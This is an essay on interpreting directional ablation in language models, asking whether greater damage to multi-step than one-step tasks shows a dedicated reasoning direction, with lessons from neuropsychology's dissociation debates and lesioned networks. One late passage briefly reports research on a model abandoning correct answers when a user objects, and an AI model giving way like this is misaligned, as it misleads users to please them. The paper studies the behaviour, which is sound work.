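# Inferring reasoning mechanisms in language models from selective ablation damage

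## Removing a direction and what the damage is taken to show

Ablation means removing part of a system to learn what that part does. Neuropsychologists have long used similar reasoning, inferring what a brain region does from what patients lose when injury destroys it. Researchers who study the inner workings of large language models deliberately delete one component of the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, then compare the model's performance on several tasks before and after. Some have found that the deletion harms performance more on tasks that require several steps of inference than on tasks that require one, and concluded that the deleted component is part of a reasoning mechanism, but this result alone is not enough to support that conclusion.

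### The residual stream and its directions

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave an early version of the description of this stream that ablation studies rely on. The vector starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer takes in a linear projection of it, computes something, and adds the output back, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the starting encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

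All communication between layers passes through a vector called the residual stream, and whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it. A result from layer 10 can therefore still be present at layer 30. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but the individual coordinates have no special meaning. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that connect the layers to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. It therefore makes more sense to look for a piece of information in a direction, meaning a fixed weighted mixture of coordinates, than in a single coordinate. If u is a vector of length one and h is the residual stream, the dot product u·h measures how far h lies along u. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation as a point that lies more or less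 far along thousands of such directions at once.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode features of their input as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, on which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Two language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and deleting one direction flattens the circle into a line without erasing it. The survey also describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers identified whether a stone was black or white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours". Whether a feature has a direction depends on describing it in the terms the model uses, and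 nobody knows in advance whether "reasoning" is such a term.

For this reason, Lee and colleagues want every claim about a direction to name the model, layer, feature and data. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate reasoning prompts from factual-recall prompts, and examines whether further training changes that direction.

Finding a direction that distinguishes two kinds of prompt shows only that the activations contain this information, and later layers may not use it. To test whether they do, one has to change the activations along that direction and observe the output.

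### The projection formula

Directional ablation is the bluntest such change. It replaces the residual stream h with

h′ = h − (u·h)u

where u has length one. The dot product measures the component along u, and the subtraction takes away exactly that much of u. Everything at right angles to u stays as it was. In two dimensions, let u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0). Then u·h = 3, the amount to subtract is (1.8, 2.4), and h′ = (3.2, −2.4). The dot product of u with h′ is 0, so a later layer that looks along u finds nothing.

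A variant sets the component to its average value, because zero may be an unusual value for that component. If μ is the average residual stream over some neutral text, the formula becomes h′ = h − (u·(h − μ))u. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, extend this from one direction to a subspace by subtracting the deviation from the mean along each of a set of perpendicular unit vectors.

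Experimenters must also decide where in the network to apply the formula. Removing the component at a single layer may not last, because later layers can add it back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore removes its direction at all 80 layers of the model.

Removing a direction also enlarges what remains of the vector, because transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer. The vector in the worked example shrank from length 5 to length 4, so rescaling would enlarge the remaining components by a quarter. Removing a direction that carries 1% of the squared length of h causes an enlargement of only about half a percent, but some directions carry a disproportionately large share. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) considers this side effect as a possible explanation of its results but rules it out,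 because swapping the component onto a random direction, which kept the length the same, had nearly the same effect as removal. Other experiments need their own check for this.

### One step and several

A one-step task takes a single retrieval or operation. For example, to complete "The capital of France is", the model has to retrieve one stored association. In a multi-step task, the answer depends on the result of at least one earlier step, which usually appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model must identify the animal as a spider, then retrieve the number of legs a spider has, which is 8.

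There is evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 does take this route. Researchers located a direction associated with the word "spider" in its middle layers and swapped the component along it for the one along the "ant" direction. The model then answered 6, the number of legs an ant has. This is stronger evidence than an ablation can give. By the standard of Lee and colleagues, a model uses a representation if changing it produces the corresponding change in the output, as happened here. Ablation produces wrong answers, but so do many other disturbances, and a fall in accuracy doesn't show what the model needed and lost.

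Discussions of these experiments also easily conflate "multi-step" with "reasoning". The spider question takes two steps, but both are recall. Conversely, each of Kean and Boix-Adsera's logic problems requires judging whether a single conditional argument is valid, which is reasoning by any ordinary standard but involves no chain of arguments. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes reasoning-intensive questions, such as (5+2)*3, from memory-intensive ones, such as the capital of the USA. Those two questions differ in number of operations, subject matter and the kind of answer required. The same direction separated the two classes across subjects, formats and languages, which is evidence against a purely verbal difference but does not show which of the remaining differences the direction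 tracks.

### The inference in premises

Written out, the argument from selective damage runs as follows.

1. Ablating the direction harms the multi-step task more than the one-step task.
2. General damage to the model does not account for the extra harm.
3. No other difference between the two tasks accounts for it.
4. Therefore the direction carries something specific to reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues identified the J-space, a set of word-linked directions. Ablating it reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but preserved performance on many shallower tasks.

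Accuracy before and after the ablation is direct evidence only about premise 1, and even then the conclusion can depend on the scale used to compare the losses. Premises 2 and 3 are claims that no other factor explains the result, so they have to be supported by further experiments, such as other ablations, other tasks, or measurements on ordinary text. Premise 3 is harder to establish because any two tasks differ in indefinitely many ways, and an experimenter can test only the differences they think of. Controlled experiments in every field have this limitation and are still worth doing, but a large effect cannot make up for a missing control.

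Line 4 also doesn't follow from premises 1 to 3. If all three are true, the model relies on the direction more for these multi-step questions than for these one-step questions, for some reason connected with having several steps, but calling that reason "reasoning" is a further claim.

### How much to conclude

The weakest conclusion worth drawing is that the direction matters to the tested task. To support it, a researcher needs to show that removing the direction harms performance on that task more than comparable removals elsewhere do. Even then, the direction could also matter to almost everything else the model does.

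A stronger conclusion is that the direction matters for chaining steps, whatever the subject. If so, ablating it should impair multi-step problems in any domain, such as geography, arithmetic or family relations, and the damage should shrink when the prompt includes the intermediate result. If the ablation breaks chains of facts about countries but leaves chains of sums intact, the direction probably has to do with countries rather than with chaining in general.

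The strongest conclusion is that the direction is a dedicated reasoning representation, one that the model uses for chaining steps and not for other work of similar difficulty. But a direction might help the model hold on to any concept it has inferred, whether for a chain of deductions, a translation or a summary. Chaining would then depend on the direction, but the direction would not be dedicated to reasoning. To rule this out, researchers have to show that the ablation spares tasks that are as hard as the multi-step ones but contain no chain. Published papers often use wording this strong. Kean and Boix-Adsera, for instance, write of "functionally specialized machinery" for logical inference after testing a battery of other tasks. A comparison of one easy task with one hard task could not support that phrase.

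### Rival explanations

Several other accounts predict the same pattern of damage with no dedicated representation at all.

- **General damage:** the ablation disturbs the whole computation, and the multi-step task has less margin to absorb the disturbance.
- **Difficulty:** the multi-step task was harder for the intact model to begin with, so an equal disturbance tips more of its answers from right to wrong.
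- **Accumulated error:** the ablation makes every step slightly less reliable, and a longer chain gives it more chances to fail.
- **Length:** multi-step questions tend to be longer, which exposes more token positions to the ablation and requires the model to connect words that lie further apart.
- **Output channel:** the direction carries a finished result to the answer token, and the two tasks differ in the kind of answer they require.
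- **Biased selection:** the researchers chose the direction because it stood out on multi-step questions, and some of its apparent selectivity comes from that choice.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations of attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. The researchers ablated heads with apparent roles in logical inference and, for comparison, heads drawn at random from those without a role. In Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, ablating the heads with roles did clearly more harm. In Mistral, another open model, accuracy fell sharply whichever set they removed. Without the random comparison, the Mistral result would have looked like evidence about logic. This study ablated heads, not directions, but the same mistake is possible with any ablation. One precaution is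 to measure severity, the overall damage, on text unrelated to the tasks. Kean and Boix-Adsera do this by computing how far the ablation shifts the model's next-token probabilities on a passage from Wikipedia.

The paper's logic problems asked for the answer 1 (valid) or 2 (invalid). At the last layer examined in Qwen3-8B, removing the two-dimensional "logic" subspace also cut accuracy on two-choice factual questions to 0% when the answers were labelled 1 and 2, but did not harm accuracy on the same questions when the labels were A and B. At that depth, the subspace was evidently carrying the output labels. The paper's claim about logic rests on an earlier layer, where removing the subspace largely spared factual questions even in the 1/2 format.

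### An invented example

This case is invented, with figures chosen to resemble a publishable result. A model has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, the same width as Qwen3-8B's. Its one-step task is to name the capital of a country. Its four-step task is to name the river that runs through the capital of the country where the director of a given film was born. The researchers ablate a target direction and, as a control, a single random direction drawn uniformly from all directions in the space.

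| | Intact model | Target direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step task | 96% | 90% | at least 95% |
| Four-step task | 85% | 66% | at least 84% |

Ablating the target direction lowers the score on the one-step task by 6 points and on the four-step task by 19, while ablating a random direction lowers neither by more than 1. All the figures in the table fit two explanations. One is that the model uses the target direction for reasoning, since removing it does about three times as much harm when the model has to chain steps, and removing an arbitrary direction does almost nothing. The other is that the four-step task is easier to disrupt, because it had a score 11 points lower before ablation, gives the model four chances to make a mistake, and has longer questions. On this second explanation, removing a single random direction out of 4,096 dimensions may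 also have been too small a change to serve as a comparison.

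## What single and double dissociations can establish

Since the 1950s, neuropsychologists have argued over how to interpret a patient who fails one task and passes another, and the invented example raises the same question. Either the injury destroyed something that only the failed task uses, or the failed task was simply easier to disrupt. A single dissociation, in which one lesion harms task A and spares task B or harms it less, is consistent with both explanations. In a double dissociation, one lesion harms A more than a second lesion does, and the second harms B more than the first does. This is much better evidence, though mainly against the single-resource account, on which both tasks draw on one shared capacity and one of them needs more of it.

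### Teuber's objection

Damage to the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber asked what this shows about the temporal lobes. In *Double Dissociation*, Davies (2010) separates two questions in Teuber's discussion. The localisation question is whether visual discrimination depends on the temporal lobes and on no other area. The dedication question is whether the temporal lobes serve visual discrimination and nothing else. A claim to have found a dedicated reasoning representation answers the dedication question.

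One might test dedication by giving the same patients a touch discrimination task. Teuber thought that a pass would settle little, since vision might just be more vulnerable to temporal damage than touch is, a case of "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization". He was drawing on Karl Lashley's work with rats. In 1930 Lashley reported that damage to any part of the cortex disturbed a rat's habit of running a complex maze if it exceeded 15% of the cortex, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as 50%. Damage between those limits could therefore produce a single dissociation between the two mazes even though no region was dedicated to complex mazes.

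Teuber's remedy was to look for a second lesion with the reverse effect. If damage to another area impairs touch and spares vision, touch cannot simply be harder to disrupt than vision. He named this pattern double dissociation and wrote that it was "what is needed for conclusive proof", though few later writers have defended the word "conclusive".

### Two patients with opposite memory losses

The best-known clinical pair is two patients known as HM and KF. After surgeons removed parts of HM's medial temporal lobe on both sides, he could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order and five in reverse. The leading model of memory in the 1960s easily accommodated this. It held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs plus additional mechanisms, which HM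 would have lost.

The same model predicts that nobody can lose short-term memory and keep the ability to form long-term memories. KF, who had suffered a severe head injury, showed this pattern. When researchers read him two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he scored normally on a test of learning paired items. Davies recounts that the psychologist Tim Shallice called such a case "theoretically impossible" when his colleague Elizabeth Warrington first suggested it. KF's results moved opinion towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material.

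HM's losses fitted the old model, so it took a patient with the opposite losses to discredit it.

### One capacity, two curves

Shallice later made Teuber's worry more precise in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988). He imagined a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This would not show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words, because rare words are more demanding to read. Shallice called this kind of dissociation, which arises from unequal demands on one shared capacity, a resource artefact.

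A performance/resource curve plots accuracy on a task against the capacity that remains after damage. The curve can have any shape as long as accuracy never falls as capacity increases, so two tasks that use the same capacity can have very different curves. Accuracy on one task might stay near 100% until most of the capacity is gone, while accuracy on the other declines from the first loss. A single lesion can then impair the second task and spare the first, producing a single dissociation even though the tasks don't use separate mechanisms.

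Two lesions to the same capacity can produce what looks like a double dissociation. In *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) describe two patients who differ only in how much of one resource they have left, 75% or 30%. Accuracy on the first task falls in proportion to the loss. Accuracy on the second follows an S-shaped curve, barely changing until about 30% of the resource is gone and then dropping steeply. The scores below use invented but typical values for the S-shaped curve.

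| | Patient with 75% of the resource | Patient with 30% of the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional task | 75% | 30% |
| S-shaped task | 98% | 10% |

The mildly injured patient scores higher on the S-shaped task than on the proportional task, and the severely injured patient shows the reverse pattern. These opposite profiles do not establish two mechanisms, because the mildly injured patient outscores the other on both tasks, as one would expect if both had damage to the same mechanism and his was milder.

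Bates and colleagues add that researchers can learn almost nothing about these curves from healthy people who all score close to 100%. The same problem arises with the intact model in an ablation study. If it scores 96% on a task before ablation, a researcher cannot tell from that score whether slight damage would barely affect performance or sharply reduce it. The researcher can find out by damaging the model in small steps and plotting its scores on both tasks, which a neurologist cannot do with a patient.

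### Why a crossover defeats the single-resource account

Shallice's solution was to compare patients with each other on the same task. Let r be the amount of the shared capacity that survives a lesion. Let accuracy on task A be f(r) and accuracy on task B be g(r), where both functions increase with r. Lesion 1 leaves an amount r₁ and lesion 2 leaves r₂. Suppose now that the results cross over:

1. Lesion 1 leaves A worse than lesion 2 does, so f(r₁) < f(r₂). Because f increases with r, it follows that r₁ < r₂.
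2. Lesion 1 leaves B better than lesion 2 does, so g(r₁) > g(r₂). Because g increases with r, it follows that r₁ > r₂.

No two numbers satisfy both conclusions, so no single capacity can produce these results, whatever the shapes of the curves. The argument also holds if the curves have flat stretches. As long as f never falls when r rises, a lower score on A still implies that less of the capacity is left.

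Each step compares different lesions on the same task. Comparing tasks A and B under the same lesion involves two unknown curves, so we can't infer anything about r from it. People who are used to looking for a task that "survives" an ablation often make this mistake. The table below shows a further ablation of the earlier invented model, this time of a second direction.

| | Intact model | Target direction removed | Second direction removed |
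|---|---|---|---|
| One-step task | 96% | 90% | 80% |
| Four-step task | 85% | 66% | 70% |

The model does worse on the four-step task than on the one-step task after either ablation, but which ablation does more harm depends on the task. Removing the target direction does less harm than removing the second direction on the one-step task (90% against 80%) and more harm on the four-step task (66% against 70%). If both tasks drew on one capacity, removing the target direction would have to leave both more and less of it than removing the second direction does.

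This comparison has two practical advantages over a single dissociation. The two ablations need not be equally severe, because a difference in severity along one scale would move both tasks in the same direction. The choice of scale also matters less, because converting accuracies to log-odds, for example, changes the size of a gap but not which of two scores on the same task is higher. The comparison does require both differences to be real, so a gap of four points needs a statistical test before it is used as evidence. Davies points out that Teuber's requirement, that each patient be normal on one task and impaired on the other, does not guarantee this, because a score just inside the normal range may hardly differ from one just outside it.

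### If more capacity can do harm

The derivation assumes that extra capacity never lowers a score. In 1988, John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter test that needs a weaker assumption. It requires a reversed association, in which the scores on two tasks move in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another. If a single process lies behind both tasks and each score depends on it monotonically, always rising or always falling with it, then the two scores must either always move together or always move in opposite directions. A reversed association therefore rules out such a process. A crossover establishes only the opposite movement, which a single process could produce by helping one task and hindering the other.

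An ablation study usually provides the extra finding without another experiment, because the intact model is a third condition. The table shows a reversed association, because removing the target direction lowers both scores, while removing the second direction instead of the target direction raises one score and lowers the other.

A reversed association implies that two processes exist, but what else it implies is less clear. Dunn and Kirsner took it to show that the processes vary independently. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, disprove this with a counter-example. In it, a task score is the sum of two processes, p₁ + p₂, which are locked together so that p₂ = −p₁². The score is then p₁ − p₁², which equals 0.16 when p₁ is 0.2, rises to 0.25 at 0.5 and falls back to 0.16 at 0.8. A second task's score simply rises with p₁. The two scores therefore rise together until p₁ reaches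 0.5 and then move in opposite directions, although p₁ alone controls both. The counter-example works because p₂ falls as p₁ rises. If the two processes and both scores rise together, a reversed association rules out locked processes, and under that assumption a crossover alone is enough to reject a single process.

So an experimenter has to consider whether damage could improve performance, as it sometimes does in artificial networks. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) removed random connections from a network that had learned to inflect English words, and in some cases the damaged network scored higher on a category of words than the undamaged one. If an ablation improves either task, the simple form of the crossover argument is no longer reliable.

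Even under the strictest assumptions that Kadlec and van Rooij consider, a reversed association is compatible with both tasks using both processes, so ruling out a single shared capacity does not show that the tasks have no processes in common.

### How little has to be separate

Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, takes this point to an extreme case. Two tasks might use the same mechanisms except for one tiny component each. Destroying either component would abolish the task that uses it and leave the other untouched, so a double dissociation can be complete even when the mechanisms are almost entirely the same. Chater gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. It would be a mistake to conclude from these two people that the two foods are digested by separate systems.

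A double dissociation can occur even if neither component is exclusive to one task. An athlete with blisters from the javelin may still put the shot well, and another with blisters from the shot may still throw the javelin, because the two events press on different parts of the same hand. Davies describes the general case, in which both tasks can use both of a system's modules, but the first task relies more on one module and the second on the other. Partial damage to each module then produces opposite dissociations. A double dissociation also doesn't require a boundary between modules. Shallice's example was a pair of patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other has the inverse pattern, yet the cells that serve the two positions belong to one continuous map.

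Chater also describes a case in which both tasks normally depend equally on the damaged part. A person normally stands and uses the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. After an injury to the right hand, the person can't write but can pick fruit with the left. After an injury to the legs, the person can't pick fruit but can write from a chair. The double dissociation arises only because each task has a back-up for a different body part. A language model may likewise have two ways to answer some questions, such as working through the steps or recalling a direct association between the first item and the last. A task may therefore survive an ablation because the model has another method for it.

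In the invented model, the crossover would therefore be good evidence that the target direction and the second direction contribute differently to the two tasks, but its size would not measure how much of the two tasks' mechanisms is separate.

### Double dissociations in damaged networks

From the late 1980s, psychologists built small neural networks that performed human tasks such as reading, then deleted parts of them and compared their performance with that of patients with brain damage. The designers knew the layout of each network, so they could check whether a double dissociation reflected real components.

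Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined a network that pronounces written words by way of their meanings. One set of connections produces a first approximation to a word's meaning, and a second, recurrent set cleans it up. Deleting 20% of the connections in the first set severely impaired the reading of abstract words but largely spared concrete ones. Deleting 70% of the recurrent connections impaired the reading of concrete words more than abstract ones. Yet the network uses all its connections for both kinds of word. Concrete words in its training vocabulary have more features of meaning, so the network learned a stronger clean-up for them and came to rely on that clean-up to read them.

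Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, considers the dispute over this double dissociation largely verbal, since the two sites contribute to different degrees and one could call them modules. That seems right. The double dissociation did identify two parts of the network with different jobs, but a researcher who knew only the scores would have mislabelled them "abstract" and "concrete", when one part made a first guess and the other refined it. Researchers who use ablation scores to label part of a language model "reasoning" could make the same error.

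Bullinaria and Chater had earlier found that many double dissociations in damaged neural networks were by-products of the networks' small size. In a small network, a single unit can carry so much of the computation that it acts as a module, and deleting it has large effects that vary in direction. As they enlarged the networks, the double dissociations gave way to single ones, in which items that followed a regular rule survived damage better than exceptions did. Avoiding the problem took tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task required. Language models are much larger than these networks, which is somewhat reassuring, but ablating one direction that carries an unusually large share of the activation could bring the problem back.

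Larger networks can still produce double dissociations. Bullinaria later obtained a full crossover in a network with 100 hidden units and no modules, trained on 200 regular items and 20 exceptions. Regularity and frequent training both protect an item from damage, but their protection weakens at different rates as damage increases. He presented the exceptions about 30 times as often as the regular items, used two kinds of damage (deleting units and deleting connections), and found levels of damage at which the results crossed. He had to balance these settings carefully, but he thinks something so contrived might happen in real life, because irregular words in natural languages tend to be the frequent ones.

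Chance can also produce a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett lesioned one trained network in 1,065 separate ways, each time deleting a random 3% of its connections. The lesions were equal in size, but their effects varied widely. Some left the network good at regular verbs and poor at irregular nouns, and others did the reverse. A researcher who saw only one network from each extreme would report a double dissociation, even though both came from the tails of the same bell curve. Part of the spread may come from small categories, since the undamaged network inflected only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns correctly, so each noun counted for 5% of its baseline score. Even so, anyone who ablates hundreds of directions and reports the two that contrast most risks making the same mistake.

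A later study by Plunkett and Bandelow (2006), which Davies discusses, shows how rare the extreme cases are. They made 13,720 random lesions to a similar network, each deleting 1% of its connections. They defined a dissociation as a score of at least 95% of baseline on one category and at most 50% on the other. By this standard, 126 damaged networks had regular verbs spared and irregular verbs impaired, and one showed the opposite.

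### A microprocessor with a Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied lesion methods to a system that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation that reproduces the state of every transistor in the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Atari games console. The behaviours they studied were three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each game.

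When Jonas and Kording removed single transistors from a simulated chip that ran three games, 1,565 of the removals had no effect and another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the other transistors were necessary for only one game. By the usual logic, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and a transistor that only Space Invaders needs make a perfect double dissociation, free of sampling error and with no doubt about the site of the damage. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip contains a Donkey Kong transistor, because the transistors implement simple operations, such as parts of an adder, that the games happen to use differently. The finding would be unlikely to generalize to a fourth game.

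*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* similarly argues, based on systematic lesions to a simple electrical system, that even in a modular system, double dissociations will typically fail to reveal what the modules are.

Each lesion to the chip correctly identified a part that a particular game needs. The error is naming the part after the task. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have meant more if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation, because the behaviour would then have isolated one function. Testing a language model on chains of steps in several subjects serves the same purpose, because it can reveal that a direction matters only to chains about countries, as a transistor on the chip mattered only to Donkey Kong.

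### An inference to the best explanation

Davies accepts nearly all these counter-examples but denies that they undermine the method. They show that a double dissociation does not entail separate modules. He argues that neuropsychologists never relied on such an entailment, any more than other scientists deduce their theories from their data. Citing the psychologist Max Coltheart, he says that neuropsychologists inferred the best available explanation. On this view, the damaged networks gave researchers more candidate explanations to compare, and a double dissociation still shifts the balance of support among them.

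Bayes' theorem gives the size of the shift. Let DD be the finding of a double dissociation, T₁ the theory that one system performs both tasks, and T₂ the theory that each task has its own. Then

Pr(T₂ | DD) / Pr(T₁ | DD) = [Pr(DD | T₂) / Pr(DD | T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)].

The first ratio on the right measures how much the finding favours T₂, and the second measures how plausible T₂ was beforehand. Davies estimates from Plunkett and Bandelow's counts that two randomly damaged copies of their single network have about a 1.3 in a million chance of forming a double dissociation. Interpreting this estimate requires the matching probability for a network with two routes, which nobody had calculated. If the two-route probability were higher, the finding would favour two routes, but they might still not be the more probable theory if other evidence weighed heavily against them.

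Davies also uses this framework to show why Teuber was right to ask for lesions at different sites, a condition that later neuropsychologists dropped. He imagines a brain with two locations. If a single system spread over both locations performs the two tasks, the probability of a double dissociation is 0.001 wherever the lesions are. If there are two systems, each may be spread over both locations, or each may have its own. The probability is still 0.001 if they are spread out. If they have separate locations, it is 0.1 when the two patients have lesions in different places and zero when the lesions are in the same place. Davies treats the two arrangements of the systems as equally likely, and does the same for lesions in the same place and in different places. A double dissociation then favours two systems by a factor of 25.5. Learning that the lesions are in different places raises the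 factor to 50.5.

These numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning suits ablation studies, where the experimenter always knows what was removed. Neuropsychologists comparing two patients have to assume that both had the same mental organisation before their injuries and that neither brain reorganised itself afterwards. Ablation studies can avoid both assumptions because a researcher can apply both ablations to the same model, whose weights stay fixed. Later layers may still partly compensate for a loss, but not through new learning.

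Davies's reply is persuasive as an account of good practice, but it requires experimenters to consider plausible rival explanations, because support for the best explanation depends on which rivals it was compared with. A paper that compares "dedicated reasoning representation" only with "no effect at all" provides little support for the first, because the second was never plausible.

### When one task contains the other

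Researchers have begun to claim double dissociations inside language models, but these are difficult to establish for multi-step reasoning because a one-step operation is often part of the multi-step task. Teuber's comparison of vision with touch did not have this problem. For example, to name the river that runs through the capital of a director's native country, a model has to work out the capital. An ablation that destroys its knowledge of capitals will ruin both this task and the one-step task of naming a country's capital. A double dissociation requires a lesion that impairs the one-step task but leaves the multi-step task intact, which is impossible when the multi-step task depends on the same operation.

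The memory model of the 1960s had the same structure, with short-term memory as a part of long-term memory. That nesting was a hypothesis, which the case of patient KF refuted. The nesting in the film question follows from how the experimenter built it, unless the model answers by some other route.

A crossover is still possible, but only within limits. If every four-step question requires the capital, and the one-step task asks for the same capitals, the four-step score cannot exceed the one-step score. In the invented example, removing the target direction left a one-step score of 90% and a four-step score of 66%. For the results to cross, removing the second direction must leave the four-step score above 66% and the one-step score between 66% and 90%. The invented scores of 80% and 70% meet these conditions. A stronger ablation that cut the one-step score to 50% would also limit the four-step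 score to at most 50%, so there would be no crossover even if the second direction carried only knowledge of capitals. The absence of a crossover between nested tasks is therefore weak evidence for a single capacity.

When a crossover appears, dividing the four-step score by the capitals score shows roughly where the damage fell. The intact model answers 85% of the four-step questions and knows 96% of the capitals, so it succeeds on about 89% of the questions for which it has the capital. Removing the second direction leaves this figure almost unchanged, at about 88%, but removing the target direction lowers it to about 73%. The target direction evidently matters to something in the four-step task other than finding the capital. That could be chaining the steps, knowing film directors, knowing rivers, or reading a longer question. Each of the other steps needs its own one-step test before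 chaining becomes the best explanation.

Apparent exceptions to the nesting deserve suspicion. Suppose an ablation stops a model from completing "The animal that spins webs is the" but not from giving the number of that animal's legs. The one-step task has failed and the two-step task has survived, which looks like the missing half of a classical double dissociation. But only the one-step task requires the model to produce the word "spider", so the ablation may have damaged the model's ability to output that word and left the concept available for further use. The result would then show a difference between using a concept and naming it, not between one-step and multi-step reasoning.

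To avoid this problem, an experimenter needs two tasks, neither of which is part of the other. Reading research uses words that break the spelling rules, such as "pint", and invented words, such as "slint". Reading one kind is not a step in reading the other, so either ability could fail alone. Bullinaria reports that the patient KT read all the regular and invented words correctly but only 47% of the irregular words, while the patient WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones.

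For language models, a promising pair of tasks is following a chain of very familiar facts and recalling one obscure fact. The experimenter chooses the questions so that the intact model scores equally well on both tasks. The chain might link France to Paris and Paris to the Seine, while the obscure fact might be the capital of a remote province. Because the chain uses no rare associations and recalling the capital takes only one step, an ablation that weakens rare associations could harm the recall and spare the chain, and an ablation that disrupts chaining could do the opposite. Copying a long list of unrelated words exactly could also serve as the task without a chain, if it is hard enough for the model.

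In some other pairs, neither task contains the other, but these pairs test a different claim. For example, a crossover between chains of geographical facts and chains of sums would be evidence about subject matter, not chaining. Two-step and four-step questions in the same domain are still nested, because the longer chain usually includes the shorter one.

If a nested pair is unavoidable and no crossover appears, the experimenter has only a single dissociation. Although Chater has doubts about double dissociations, he thinks a single one can strongly constrain theories when whole classes of them cannot reproduce it. His example is people who lose the ability to read invented words but largely keep the ability to read whole words, a pattern that some network models of reading had difficulty reproducing. The single-resource account can easily explain greater damage to a harder task, so a single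 dissociation counts against it only if the task that suffers more is no harder for the intact model than the task that suffers less.

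## Finding and removing the direction

Anyone running an ablation must choose which direction to test and what to replace it with. Either choice can reduce performance more on a multi-step task than on a one-step task because of factors unrelated to reasoning.

### Three ways to find a direction

The simplest way to find the direction is to take a difference of means. The experimenter runs two sets of prompts through the model, records the residual stream at one layer and token position, averages the recordings for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used this method on Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B to find a direction that separates requests the model answers from requests it responds to with a clarifying question.

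Another method is to train a probe, a classifier that tells the two sets of activations apart, and use its weights as the direction. In the Llama study, each activation has 8,192 coordinates and there are only 100 examples, so a probe can fit any labels perfectly, and only its accuracy on examples it wasn't trained on is informative.

The third method is to optimise a direction or subspace on the task. Kean and Boix-Adsera trained a subspace so that the model's next-token probabilities on logic problems stayed nearly the same when everything outside the subspace was set to its average value. They then ablated the subspace to see whether the model needed it. The training objective depends only on the output, so any subspace that delivers the right answer token can satisfy it, whether that subspace carries the inference or only the answer.

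All three methods pick up whatever differs between the two sets of prompts. Suppose the residual stream has perpendicular directions for chaining, prompt length and difficulty, and multi-step prompts score higher on average than one-step prompts by 2 on chaining, 3 on prompt length and 2 on difficulty. The difference of means combines all three, and its squared length is 4 + 9 + 4 = 17, of which chaining contributes 4, or 24%. Using more prompts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change these proportions.

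The Llama study checked for this problem by applying the same kind of probe to the activations of a model with 1 billion parameters that had never produced the responses in question. The probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72 on that model, compared with 0.87 on the original and 0.5 for guessing. It did better than guessing because some requests were more ambiguous than others, and any competent model represents that. For a reasoning direction, one could run the same check on a small model that fails the multi-step questions.

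Matching the prompts helps more. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction behind a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They tried several objections on each question and kept the questions on which the model sometimes abandoned its answer and sometimes kept it. They then took the difference in activations between the two outcomes within each question and averaged across questions, which cancels the effect of question difficulty. The matched conversations still differed in the type of objection. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of the attention heads in the first layer separated the two outcomes better than their shuffled-label thresholds. Heads that early cannot yet encode what the model is about to do, so they were probably picking up the wording.

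A matched pair for multi-step questions might be "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and "The number of legs on the spider that spins webs is". The prompts have the same answer and nearly the same length, but the second gives the intermediate step. The second is also easier, so the prompts still differ in difficulty even though their wording is matched.

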